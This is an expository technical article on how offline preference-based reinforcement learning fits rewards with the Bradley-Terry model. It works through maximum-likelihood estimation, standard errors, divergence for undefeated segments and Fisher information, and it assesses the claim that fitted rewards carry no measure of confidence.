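# Offline preference-based reinforcement learning and the Bradley-Terry model: why maximum-likelihood rewards carry no measure of confidence

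## How does offline preference-based reinforcement learning turn comparisons into a reward?

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, such as a robot controller, on stored recordings of behaviour and stored human judgments about which of two recordings is better. A program first fits a numerical reward to the judgments and then searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. The system takes no new actions and people make no new judgments while it learns, so the method is attractive where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Developers of large language models use a closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to shape chatbots' answers.

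Most versions of the method fit the reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. They choose the rewards that make the recorded judgments most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) object that real datasets contain far more comparisons of some behaviours than of others, and that a maximum-likelihood reward doesn't reflect the difference. A behaviour that people compared twice can get the same reward as one they compared two thousand times.

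### Comparing behaviour instead of writing a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) deals with an agent that acts in a sequence of steps. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly at random. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks actions. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the whole course of behaviour, usually with later rewards counting for less. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, write the goal in the standard way, as a policy that maximises the expected return

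$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and the expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's choices and the randomness of the environment.

All of this assumes that somebody has written down $r$, but for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A designer can write a simple approximation, but an agent that maximises it will often fail to do what the designer wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but it is hard to demonstrate how a machine with many joints and a non-human body should move.

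People can usually still recognise good behaviour when they see it, and Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested exact scores taken from the true reward rather than from people. On simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict these scores did much worse than one trained on comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

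A preference label records which of two segments, or stretches of recorded states and actions, a person preferred. In the 2017 experiments the segments were video clips of one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. They could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a preference for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward, although the human-feedback results come from a single training run per task. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

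### From recordings to a policy

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons online, while the policy was learning. People compared clips of the policy's new behaviour, and the reward model trained on the growing set of labels. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the agent performed poorly. As the policy changed, the agent reached situations that the early comparisons did not represent, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. The researchers concluded that people should keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

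Offline methods give that up because fresh behaviour has costs of its own. To compare new behaviour, as Shin and colleagues point out, a person must watch it happen in the physical world, which can be unsafe, or in a simulator that someone has made realistic enough for the purpose. A recorded segment only needs replaying. The offline pipeline then has five steps:

1. Someone collects a dataset of behaviour: long sequences of states, actions and next states, without rewards. The behaviour can come from experts, from mediocre policies, from agents doing other tasks or from random actions.
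2. People compare pairs of segments cut from the dataset. The set of labelled pairs is usually much smaller than the dataset.
3. A program fits a reward model to the labels. The reward model is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that takes a state and an action and returns a number.
4. The reward model assigns a reward to every step in the full dataset, including all the steps that no person ever judged.
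5. An offline RL algorithm computes a policy from the dataset and its new rewards, as if the rewards had been there from the beginning.

The fourth step requires a lot of extrapolation. In one of Shin and colleagues' experiments, a ball had to reach a target in a small maze. The dataset held one million steps, and the reward model learned from 15 comparisons. The resulting policy came close to one trained on the true reward. In a larger maze, 15 comparisons were not enough. Both results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because a program used the true reward to label the comparisons, without human error.

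These experiments were also not strictly offline. The algorithm of Shin and colleagues searches the recorded data for informative pairs and asks a person about them one at a time, so the person has to be available while the reward model trains. Xu and colleagues instead assume a fixed set of labels collected in advance. Gaps in the labels are harder to repair in that setting, and the objection to maximum-likelihood rewards is strongest there.

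An offline RL algorithm has to be conservative about actions that are absent from the data. It can only extrapolate their value, and because it selects actions with high estimated values, it tends to pick ones it has overestimated. It can't correct the mistake by trying those actions in the environment. Two common remedies, described in *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), are to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour and to subtract a penalty from the estimated value of actions outside the data.

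Neither remedy takes the preference labels into account. A step can be common in the dataset but unlike anything a person has compared, and an ordinary offline RL algorithm will then use its predicted reward as if it were correct.

Conservatism of this kind can also hide a bad reward model. Shin and colleagues ran offline RL on standard benchmark datasets after replacing every reward with the dataset average, which makes the reward useless. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, the policy scored 1,193 with the useless reward and 1,152 with the true one. Their explanation is that many offline RL algorithms behave much like imitation of the dataset, so good recorded behaviour leads to a good policy whatever the reward. In the larger maze, where the data consist of trips to random places, the score fell from 134.6 with the true reward to 30.5 with the useless one, below the 44.8 of a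 random policy. A good policy is therefore evidence of a good reward model only on tasks where a useless reward would have led to a bad policy.

When the data are varied, a learned reward can produce behavior that no single recording contains. Shin and colleagues had recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open area. None of the recordings contained a complete circuit. One of the researchers compared segments, preferring counter-clockwise movement, and the pipeline then produced a policy that circled the area indefinitely by joining pieces of different recordings.

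### The Bradley-Terry model

The third step of the pipeline needs a link between rewards, which nobody observes, and labels, which people provide. The usual link starts from the assumption that a person judges a segment by its total reward. For two segments of $k$ steps each, the totals are

$$R_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s_t^1, a_t^1), \qquad R_2 = \sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s_t^2, a_t^2).$$

The Bradley-Terry model adds that the log-odds of preferring segment 1 equal the difference between the totals. If $P$ is the probability that the person prefers segment 1,

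$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = R_1 - R_2 .$$

Taking exponentials on both sides and solving for $P$ gives the form in which most papers print the model:

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two segments with equal rewards are each preferred with probability one half. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward segment a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives it 0.95. The reward difference therefore determines preference strength, meaning how far the probability of preferring one segment is from one half.

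*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen justifications for treating the log-odds of a preference as a difference in rewards. One of the simplest, which it traces to a 1955 paper by Good, is that odds should multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer segment 1 to segment 2 at odds of 2 to 1, and segment 2 to segment 3 at odds of 3 to 1, then they should prefer segment 1 to segment 3 at odds of 6 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the log-odds add up for every possible chain only if each segment has a number and the log-odds are the difference between two numbers. Another justification, from psychology, supposes that a person perceives the reward of each segment with some random error and picks the segment whose reward seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow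 the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The assumption can be false. Giving each segment a single number puts all segments in one order, so the model cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The assumption also implies that people almost never err when two segments' numbers are far apart. At a difference of 5, the probability of choosing the worse segment is below 1%. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people sometimes slip however obvious the answer is, and they assumed in their own fit that 10% of answers were random.

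### Fitting the rewards

Given $N$ labelled pairs, let $y_n$ be 1 if the person preferred the first segment of pair $n$ and 0 if the person preferred the second, and let $\Delta_n$ be the first segment's total reward minus the second's under the current reward model. If the labels are independent of one another once the rewards are fixed, the probability of the whole set of labels is a product with one factor per pair, and its logarithm is a sum:

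$$\ell(\psi) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( y_n \log \sigma(\Delta_n) + (1-y_n) \log \sigma(-\Delta_n) \Big).$$

Here $\psi$ denotes the reward model's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the $\psi$ that maximizes $\ell$.

This fit is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is whether the person preferred the first segment, and the predictor is the difference between the two segments. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the fit is exactly a logistic regression without an intercept, in which each feature enters as its total in the first segment minus its total in the second. If the reward is a neural network, it is no longer linear in the features, but the function to optimise stays the same. Machine-learning papers usually negate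 $\ell$, divide by the number of pairs and call the result the cross-entropy loss. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the online version of the method, presents reward learning as a binary classification problem.

The gradient of the log-likelihood, which tells the training program how to change the parameters, has a simple form. The derivative of $\log\sigma(x)$ is $1-\sigma(x)$, and that of $\log\sigma(-x)$ is $-\sigma(x)$. Putting these into the sum and collecting terms leaves

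$$\nabla_\psi\, \ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( y_n - \sigma(\Delta_n) \big)\, \nabla_\psi \Delta_n .$$

Each pair contributes to the gradient of the log-likelihood the gap between the label and the predicted probability, times the direction in parameter space that widens the difference between the two segments' rewards. If the reward model gives the chosen segment a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.5 and the pair pushes the two rewards apart. If the model already gives it 0.95, the gap is 0.05 and the pair has little effect. At the maximum, the contributions from all the pairs sum to zero.

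### What the labels leave undetermined

Rewards enter the likelihood only as differences. Adding 10 to the total reward of every segment leaves every $\Delta_n$ and the probability of every label unchanged, so no amount of data can determine the absolute level of the rewards. Statisticians choose a level by convention, setting one item's reward to 0 or requiring all rewards to sum to 0. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their reward model's output to have zero mean and constant spread before passing it to the RL algorithm.

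This ambiguity is mostly harmless for a policy. Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the return of all policies equally if their episodes have the same number of steps. But if episodes can end early, a positive constant favours policies that prolong them, and a negative constant favours policies that end them sooner.

The unit of reward is also a convention. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, divide each segment's total reward by a positive number, the temperature, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling both the temperature and all the rewards changes no probability. With the temperature set to 1, as is common, the fitted difference in reward between two segments is larger when people choose the better one more reliably.

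A more serious ambiguity is how to divide a segment's reward among its steps. A person judges whole segments, but the RL algorithm needs a reward for each state and action. Suppose that a segment of two steps should have a total reward of 0.4. Step rewards of 0.4 and 0 fit the label just as well as 0 and 0.4, or 10 and −9.6. In practice, the choice is narrower because similar steps appear in other labelled segments and a neural network tends to give similar inputs similar outputs.

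How well this works depends on the task. Pang and colleagues argue that learning rewards for individual steps from whole segments mixes in information unrelated to each step and makes the learned reward unstable. Yang and colleagues compared learned with true rewards on two tasks with a simulated walking robot. The learned rewards bunched in the middle of the range, and policies that relied on them earned clearly lower returns. Both groups were arguing for their own alternatives, so they probably chose examples that show the problem clearly. Shorter segments would reduce the ambiguity, but Christiano and colleagues found that shorter clips yield less information per comparison, though more per frame, and settled on the shortest clips that people could follow without struggling.

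### An old model in current use

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 (some authors give 1928), long before its use in machine learning. He used it to rate chess players and called the ratings *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952, and it is named after them. The Elo ratings now used in chess are based on a closely related idea. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists applications in sports, psychometrics, the study of voting and machine learning.

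Christiano and colleagues were the first to make preference learning work with deep neural networks on complex tasks, though others had learned from preferences before them. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) then used recorded data for both the comparisons and the policy learning in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. The benchmark experiments described above come from the extended version of that work.

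The fit has hardly changed since. Pang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing offline approaches still use the Bradley-Terry model. Yang and colleagues (2026) describe reward fitting followed by offline RL as the typical pipeline. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model with the same formula and cross-entropy loss on recorded comparisons from several tasks, in order to transfer it to a new one. RLHF also uses the formula, but its reward model scores a language model's whole response to a prompt. The fit is therefore the common starting point, although Pang and colleagues replace it with another kind of model, and Yang and colleagues do without a separate reward model.

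### Three segments

For example, people compare three segments, A, B and C, only with a reference segment. We can set the reference's reward to 0 because only differences in reward matter. A wins 3 of 5 comparisons, B wins 300 of 500, and C wins its only one.

For a segment with total reward $R$ that wins $w$ of $m$ comparisons against the reference, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(R) = w \log \sigma(R) + (m-w)\log\sigma(-R),$$

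and its derivative is $w - m\,\sigma(R)$. The derivative is zero where $\sigma(R) = w/m$, that is, where the predicted probability of winning equals the observed share of wins. Solving for the reward gives

$$\hat{R} = \log\frac{w}{m-w} .$$

| Segment | Wins | Comparisons | Share of wins | Maximum-likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | log(3/2) = 0.405 |
| B | 300 | 500 | 0.6 | log(300/200) = log(3/2) = 0.405 |
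| C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | no finite value |

Segments A and B both receive a reward of 0.405, so an offline RL algorithm given these rewards has no basis for treating them differently. The number of comparisons multiplies the logarithms in the log-likelihood, but it cancels when one solves for the maximum.

For C the formula divides by zero. The derivative of the log-likelihood is $1-\sigma(R)$, which is positive for every $R$, so a higher reward always fits the single label better. The label has a probability of 0.5 at a reward of 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.993 at 5, but no finite reward brings it to 1. Fang and colleagues note that the same happens to any item that wins all its comparisons.

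The example is simplified, because few real datasets contain 500 comparisons of the same two segments. In RLHF, there is typically one comparison per prompt, according to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026). Recorded robot movements also rarely repeat exactly. A neural reward model learns about a segment largely from comparisons of similar segments, and it isn't obvious how many of those should count as evidence about the original one. The three segments are still useful because they let us calculate exactly what the fit keeps and what it drops.

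### Two kinds of uncertainty

A and B differ in how much anyone can know about them, and uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward that more comparisons would reduce. Xu and colleagues attribute it to a lack of sufficient data and mean this kind when they discuss sparsely compared behaviour. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that would remain however much data one collected. It comes partly from the labels, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, and partly from the environment, where the same action in the same state can turn out well or badly.

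Segment B has little epistemic uncertainty but considerable aleatoric uncertainty. After 500 comparisons, we can be fairly sure that people prefer it to the reference about 60% of the time, but the outcome of the next comparison is still not much easier to predict than a coin toss. Segment A has the same share of wins, so the best estimate of its aleatoric uncertainty is the same, but that estimate is much less reliable. Five comparisons could easily have come out 3 to 2 if people slightly preferred the reference, or if they preferred A by a wide margin.

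Collecting more labels helps with A but hardly at all with B. The distinction can be difficult to apply, though. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), which deals with language models, says that the two kinds of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart and treats a high value of either as a warning that the reward is unreliable. For example, Segment C's one win is what we would expect if people preferred it to the reference 99 times out of 100, but it would also happen half the time if the two were equally good.

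## What does the maximum-likelihood reward leave out?

Xu and colleagues object that the fitted reward doesn't show how unevenly people compared the segments. A rarely compared segment can rank near the top, even though a few more labels might change its rank substantially. They write that the Bradley-Terry model "lacks sensitivity to inherent uncertainties from preference datasets", because it is usually fitted by maximum likelihood. Training then optimizes the policy for the highest expected reward, however little evidence supports it.

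Elsewhere they call maximum likelihood "insensitive to the underlying confidence in human preferences". "Confidence" here means how firmly all the labels together determine a segment's reward, not how sure a person felt when choosing between two segments.

### Why comparisons pile up on some segments

On this account, the unevenness comes from the policies that produced the recordings. One policy may do nearly the same thing on every attempt, so the dataset contains many copies of a few segments. Another may behave differently each time, because its choices are random or because the environment disturbs it, and so produce many segments that occur only once or twice. A program that draws pairs at random from the whole pool will compare the copied segments often and each unusual segment rarely. Xu and colleagues give the example of an operator who likes taking risks and steers a robot into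 unfamiliar surroundings. Recordings from such places vary more than recordings of routine work, so each gets fewer comparisons.

The number of comparisons per segment varied widely in three Gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent moves from square to square and exactly the same segment can recur. In the first maze, a tenth of the eight-step segments had 3 comparisons or fewer and nine tenths had 11 or fewer, but one had 1,277. The other two mazes showed the same pattern, with maximums of 1,011 and 617.

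These counts show that the mechanism can produce extreme unevenness, but not how common it is in data from real users, because the researchers built the unevenness in. They trained one kind of policy to take a short route through an area with random disturbances and another kind to go around it. They also used a program to produce the labels, and it marked the risky route as preferred 60% of the time. That is the same share of wins as for segments A and B, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same reward difference of 0.405.

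### Equal rewards from unequal evidence

The part of the objection that concerns statistics is easy to check on segments A and B, which share a reward of 0.405. What differs is the standard error, which measures how far an estimate would typically move if people made all the comparisons again from scratch. For a segment that wins a share $p$ of $m$ comparisons with the reference, it is approximately

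$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p\,(1-p)}} .$$

The standard error is $1/\sqrt{5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.91$ for A and $1/\sqrt{500 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} = 0.09$ for B. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true reward in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

| Segment | Wins | Reward | Standard error | 95% interval for the reward | Same interval as a chance of winning |
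|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 5 | 0.405 | 0.91 | −1.38 to 2.19 | 20% to 90% |
| B | 300 of 500 | 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.23 to 0.58 | 56% to 64% |

A's interval extends well below the reference's reward of 0, while B's lies wholly above it.

The formula is an approximation, and a rough one with five comparisons. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution puts A's chance of winning between 15% and 95%. For B, the two methods give almost the same range.

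Suppose people really do prefer each segment to the reference 60% of the time, and we collect the labels again many times. A can win anywhere from zero to five of its five comparisons. One to four wins give rewards of −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39, while zero or five wins give no finite reward. In nearly a third of the repetitions, A would win two comparisons or fewer and get a reward below that of the reference. With 500 comparisons, B would get a reward below that of the reference only a few times in a million.

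The shared reward of 0.405 hides all of this, so on this point the objection is correct.

### Rewards that grow without limit

Segment C has a different problem, since its single win leaves it without a finite maximum-likelihood reward. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) presents a faster algorithm for computing maximum-likelihood rankings. The algorithm assigns infinite strength in a single step to any competitor that won all its games, whereas Zermelo's classical algorithm approaches the same value but needs infinitely many steps to reach it.

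A segment that wins all 200 of its comparisons gets the same infinite reward as C. Newman (2022) points out in *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* that maximum likelihood then cannot distinguish two such competitors. This is a more extreme form of the problem with A and B.

The likelihood can also lack a maximum when no segment has won or lost every comparison. Suppose D and E have each beaten the other, F and G have each beaten the other, and the only comparison between the pairs is one that D won against F. Raising the rewards of D and E by the same amount doesn't change the probability of the labels within each pair, but it makes D's win over F more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the gap between the pairs grows without limit.

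The general condition uses a graph with a point for each segment and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. According to Fang and colleagues, Ford published a theorem in 1957 that a finite and unique maximum exists if and only if this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can get from any point to any other by following arrows. Equivalently, however one divides the segments into two groups, each group must contain a segment that has beaten one in the other group. A, B and the reference satisfy the condition, but C doesn't because no arrow leads to it.

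A segment that people compared only once always breaks the condition, since it has either no wins or no losses. A segment with three comparisons and a true winning chance of 60% will win all three or lose all three 28% of the time. With five comparisons, the figure is still 9%. All three Gridworld datasets contain segments with a single comparison, so if each segment had its own reward, none of them would have a finite maximum-likelihood solution.

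People who compute rankings can avoid this problem by leaving competitors out. Newman removed three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance in wild vervets so that the graph would be strongly connected. For international football, he kept only the largest strongly connected group of national teams. Leaving items out doesn't help much in offline preference-based RL, because the reward model must still assign a number to every step in the dataset.

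In a neural reward model, comparisons of similar segments can limit C's reward, but the same problem can affect all the network's outputs together. If the network orders every labelled pair correctly, multiplying all its outputs by any number greater than 1 makes every label more probable, so the likelihood again has no maximum. The size of the rewards then depends on when training stops or on any penalty the designer has placed on large values.

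Suppose a program fits the reward for C alone, starting at 0 and repeatedly adding a tenth of the gradient $1-\sigma(R)$. The reward passes 0.405, the value for A and B, within ten steps. It is about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. C has the least evidence but ends up with the highest reward, and its exact value depends on how long training runs rather than on anything people said about C.

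### A prior nobody chose

Newman traces the divergence to a hidden assumption in maximum likelihood that every reward, however large, is as plausible as any other before seeing the data. In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution called the prior describes what is plausible before seeing the data. Multiplying it by the likelihood and normalizing gives the posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. If every reward is equally plausible beforehand, the prior is flat and the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood, so its highest point is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

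A flat prior over all numbers is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and it places "all but a vanishing fraction of its weight on arbitrarily large values". If rewards are uniform between −100 and 100, only 5% of the probability lies between −5 and 5. If the range widens to −1,000 to 1,000, only 0.5% does. A segment with a reward above 5 beats the reference more than 99% of the time, and one with a reward below −5 loses more than 99% of the time. Using a flat prior therefore means assuming that nearly every segment either almost always beats the reference or almost always loses to it.

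When a segment has both wins and losses, the labels easily outweigh this assumption. In a graph that isn't strongly connected, nothing in the data counteracts it, and the rewards diverge. Newman solves this with a prior that makes very large rewards implausible, and Xu and colleagues use a variant of it.

The diagnosis depends on the scale. We could instead place a flat prior on C's chance of beating the reference. That prior is proper, since the chance lies between 0 and 1, but the posterior for C still peaks at a chance of 1, which corresponds to an infinite reward. Newman notes in his companion paper that the peak of a posterior moves when the scale changes, and he chooses to work with the scores themselves. The flat prior therefore helps explain the divergence, but the more basic reason is that C's only label puts no upper limit on its reward.

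### What the citation supports

Xu and colleagues cite the 2023 journal version of Newman's paper on computing rankings for their claim that maximum likelihood is insensitive to confidence. Newman's argument about priors in that paper concerns divergence, so it explains why C has no finite reward. It doesn't explain why A and B have the same reward, because they belong to a strongly connected graph and their rewards are finite whether or not one accepts flat priors. The claim about A and B is true, but it has a different justification.

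The two problems also need different solutions. Any mild penalty on large rewards, or stopping the training early, makes C's reward finite, but neither gives the RL algorithm any indication that this reward is based on one comparison. Standard errors for A and B would show the difference in evidence without changing either reward.

Xu and colleagues describe the hidden prior differently from Newman in two ways. They write that a uniform prior places "a vanishing fraction" of its weight on arbitrarily large values. This omits "all but", probably by mistake, and so reverses the meaning. The more important difference is that the uniform prior in their formula covers a bounded range, from the lowest possible total reward to the highest, so rewards that would otherwise diverge stop at the limit. If the reward for each step lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total ranges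 from −10 to 10, and both C and a segment with 200 wins out of 200 get exactly 10. This could be harder to notice than an infinite value, since 10 looks like an ordinary reward.

### The number of comparisons is in the likelihood

The likelihood does depend on the number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues' formula weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset. This count drops out at the maximum, but it strongly affects the rest of the likelihood curve.

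A reward of 0 would mean that people have no preference. A's labels are only 1.1 times as probable at a reward of 0.405 as at 0, so they give little reason to favor either value. B's labels are about 24,000 times as probable. Both likelihood curves peak at 0.405, but A's is nearly flat around the peak and B's falls steeply on both sides.

The second derivative of the log-likelihood measures this steepness. Differentiating $w - m\,\sigma(R)$, the first derivative for a segment with $w$ wins in $m$ comparisons, gives

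$$\ell''(R) = -\,m\,\sigma(R)\,\big(1-\sigma(R)\big),$$

and at the maximum, where $\sigma(R)$ equals the share of wins $p$, the curvature is $m\,p\,(1-p)$ with a minus sign. Without the minus sign, this quantity is called the Fisher information. It is 1.2 for A and 120 for B. The standard error is one over its square root, which is where the formula for the 0.91 and 0.09 above comes from.

For C, the Fisher information shrinks towards zero as the reward grows, so the standard error grows without limit. This is a reasonable warning that the reward is uncertain, but the formula no longer gives a useful interval. The exact binomial calculation still works, and it puts C's chance of winning between 2.5% and 100%.

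People often divide the log-likelihood by the number of labelled pairs, which can obscure all this. The division doesn't move the maximum, but it also divides the curvature by the number of pairs. Computing standard errors from the averaged loss therefore requires multiplying its curvature by that number first.

These standard errors also depend on the assumptions behind the fit. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, or if one person with unusual tastes supplied most of B's labels, the 500 comparisons contain less information about what people in general prefer than the formula implies.

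### Segments that share opponents

Real comparisons rarely go through a single reference segment, so the Fisher information for a whole dataset is a matrix with one row and one column per segment. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) writes it out. Apart from a common scaling, the entry for two different segments $i$ and $j$ is

$$-\,n_{ij}\,p_{ij}\,(1-p_{ij}),$$

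where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times people compared the two and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that they prefer $i$. Each entry on the diagonal is the sum of the other entries in its row with the sign reversed. The number of comparisons of every pair therefore appears directly in the matrix.

Mathematicians call a matrix of this form a weighted graph Laplacian. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) shows that the Fisher information is also a weighted graph Laplacian in a broader family of comparison models, and uses it to compute 95% confidence intervals for players' scores and the differences between them.

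The same kind of matrix describes an electrical circuit in which a wire joins each pair of segments that people have compared, with a conductance of $n_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$. The effective resistance between two segments is then approximately the variance (the squared standard error) of the estimated difference between their rewards. More comparisons of a pair increase the conductance of its wire, and each additional path between two segments lowers the resistance between them.

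In the running example, the path from A to B goes through the reference. The wire from A has a resistance of $1/1.2 = 0.833$ and the wire from B a resistance of $1/120 = 0.008$. They add up to 0.842, so the standard error of the difference between A and B is the square root of that, 0.92. It is large despite B's 500 comparisons because A has only five. Suppose people then compare A directly with B 20 times and prefer each 10 times. The standard error of the difference drops to 0.40. A's standard error relative to the reference also drops, from 0.91 to 0.41, although nobody has compared A with the reference again.

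So the number of comparisons, the focus of the objection, is only a rough guide to how well the data determine a segment's reward. That also depends on which segments it was compared with, how well the data determine their rewards, and how one-sided the results were. A segment with 495 wins in 500 comparisons has a standard error of 0.45, five times B's, because results that nearly always go the same way only loosely determine the size of the difference in reward.

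### Confidence intervals for many segments

Textbook theory justifies these intervals when the number of unknown rewards stays fixed as the number of labels grows. Fang and colleagues note that the classical results don't directly apply to a large set of comparisons in which each new item adds an unknown reward. Statisticians have had to prove separately that the estimates approach the true rewards and that their errors follow a normal distribution, which the factor of 1.96 assumes.

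Simons and Yao did this in 1999 for tournaments in which every item is compared with every other. It proved much harder for datasets in which each item is compared with only a few others. One method that Fang and colleagues describe covers such datasets, but it needs each pair to be compared on the order of $(K \log K)^2$ times, where $K$ is the number of items. For 500 items, that is nearly ten million comparisons per pair.

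Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, removed this requirement. In their setting, chance decides which pairs of items meet: each possible pair enters the dataset independently with the same probability, and people then compare it $L$ times. Their theorem needs the following conditions:

- The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and are independent.
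- The gap between the highest and the lowest true reward stays below a fixed limit as the number of items grows, so that no comparison is a foregone conclusion.
- The average number of opponents per item is much larger than $(\log K)^{3/2}$. This is only slightly more than the number needed to connect all the items at all.

Under these conditions, a finite maximum exists with a probability close to 1, and the error of each estimated reward is approximately normal with the standard error

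$$\text{SE}(\hat{R}_i) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{L \sum_{j} p_{ij}\,(1-p_{ij})}},$$

where the sum runs over the opponents of item $i$. The result holds even if people compare each pair only once. One can fill in the probabilities from the fitted rewards, so the interval requires nothing beyond the data. (In the paper's printed formula for the interval, the normal quantile is multiplied by the inverse of the standard error where the theorem implies the standard error itself.)

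With a single opponent, the formula is the same as the one for A and B. With many opponents, the formula can ignore the uncertainty about each opponent's own reward, because those errors largely average out. Gao and colleagues point out that an item with more comparisons should have a shorter interval, and that their intervals have this property. The length of the interval therefore provides the measure of confidence that, according to the objection, the maximum-likelihood reward lacks.

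They also show that, in this setting, no other method can achieve a smaller total squared error than maximum likelihood over every small neighbourhood of the true rewards as the number of items grows. Maximum likelihood therefore makes good use of the labels under these conditions, but it doesn't measure how accurate the resulting estimate is.

It is less clear how much this helps with the data that worry Xu and colleagues. Gao and colleagues checked the normal approximation in simulations with one comparison per pair, and the results matched the theory well from 500 items upwards. But with 500 items, each item was compared with about 240 others on average, whereas nine tenths of the segments in the first Gridworld had 11 comparisons or fewer. The theorem describes what happens as the number of items grows, so it can't guarantee that an interval based on a handful of comparisons is accurate.

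Uneven numbers of comparisons also cause difficulty. Gao and colleagues allow the probability of a comparison to vary between pairs, but only if the highest probability is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest. Fang and colleagues explain that results for more general datasets usually still require some balance between items with many comparisons and items with few, because errors for rarely compared items shrink slowly and can make the estimates for the other items less accurate.

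In the most recent work, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove that the maximum-likelihood rewards approach the true ones for general fixed patterns of comparisons. Their bound on the error for a pair of items depends on both the effective resistance between the two and how well connected the whole graph is. They still need a balancing condition to show that the error is approximately normal, which the confidence intervals rely on. The theory behind the intervals is therefore least complete for very uneven data, where users would need them most.

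These results all assume a separate reward for each item. A neural reward model instead shares a very large number of parameters across all segments, which makes the curvature much harder to compute and interpret.

### What the pipeline discards

The objection is therefore right about the fitted reward but too broad if applied to the Bradley-Terry model or the likelihood. The model is an assumption about how rewards lead to labels, regardless of how many labels there are. The likelihood depends on both the share of wins and the number of comparisons. The program then loses the information about the number of comparisons by keeping only the location of the maximum and discarding the rest of the likelihood curve.

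Maximum-likelihood estimation doesn't have to leave out confidence. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, and ordinary statistical software reports a standard error for every coefficient. For segments like A and B, one extra number per segment, such as the Fisher information, would be enough to recover the number of comparisons. The reward of 0.405 corresponds to a 60% share of wins, so dividing the Fisher information by $0.6 \times 0.4$ gives $1.2/0.24 = 5$ comparisons for A and $120/0.24 = 500$ for B.

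## Can a preference label show how sure the person was?

An ordinary preference label can't show how sure the person was, because it records only which of two segments they chose. Someone who found the choice obvious and someone who guessed leave the same entry in the dataset if they pick the same segment. The standard errors calculated above don't show this either, because they measure how much evidence the whole dataset provides about a reward.

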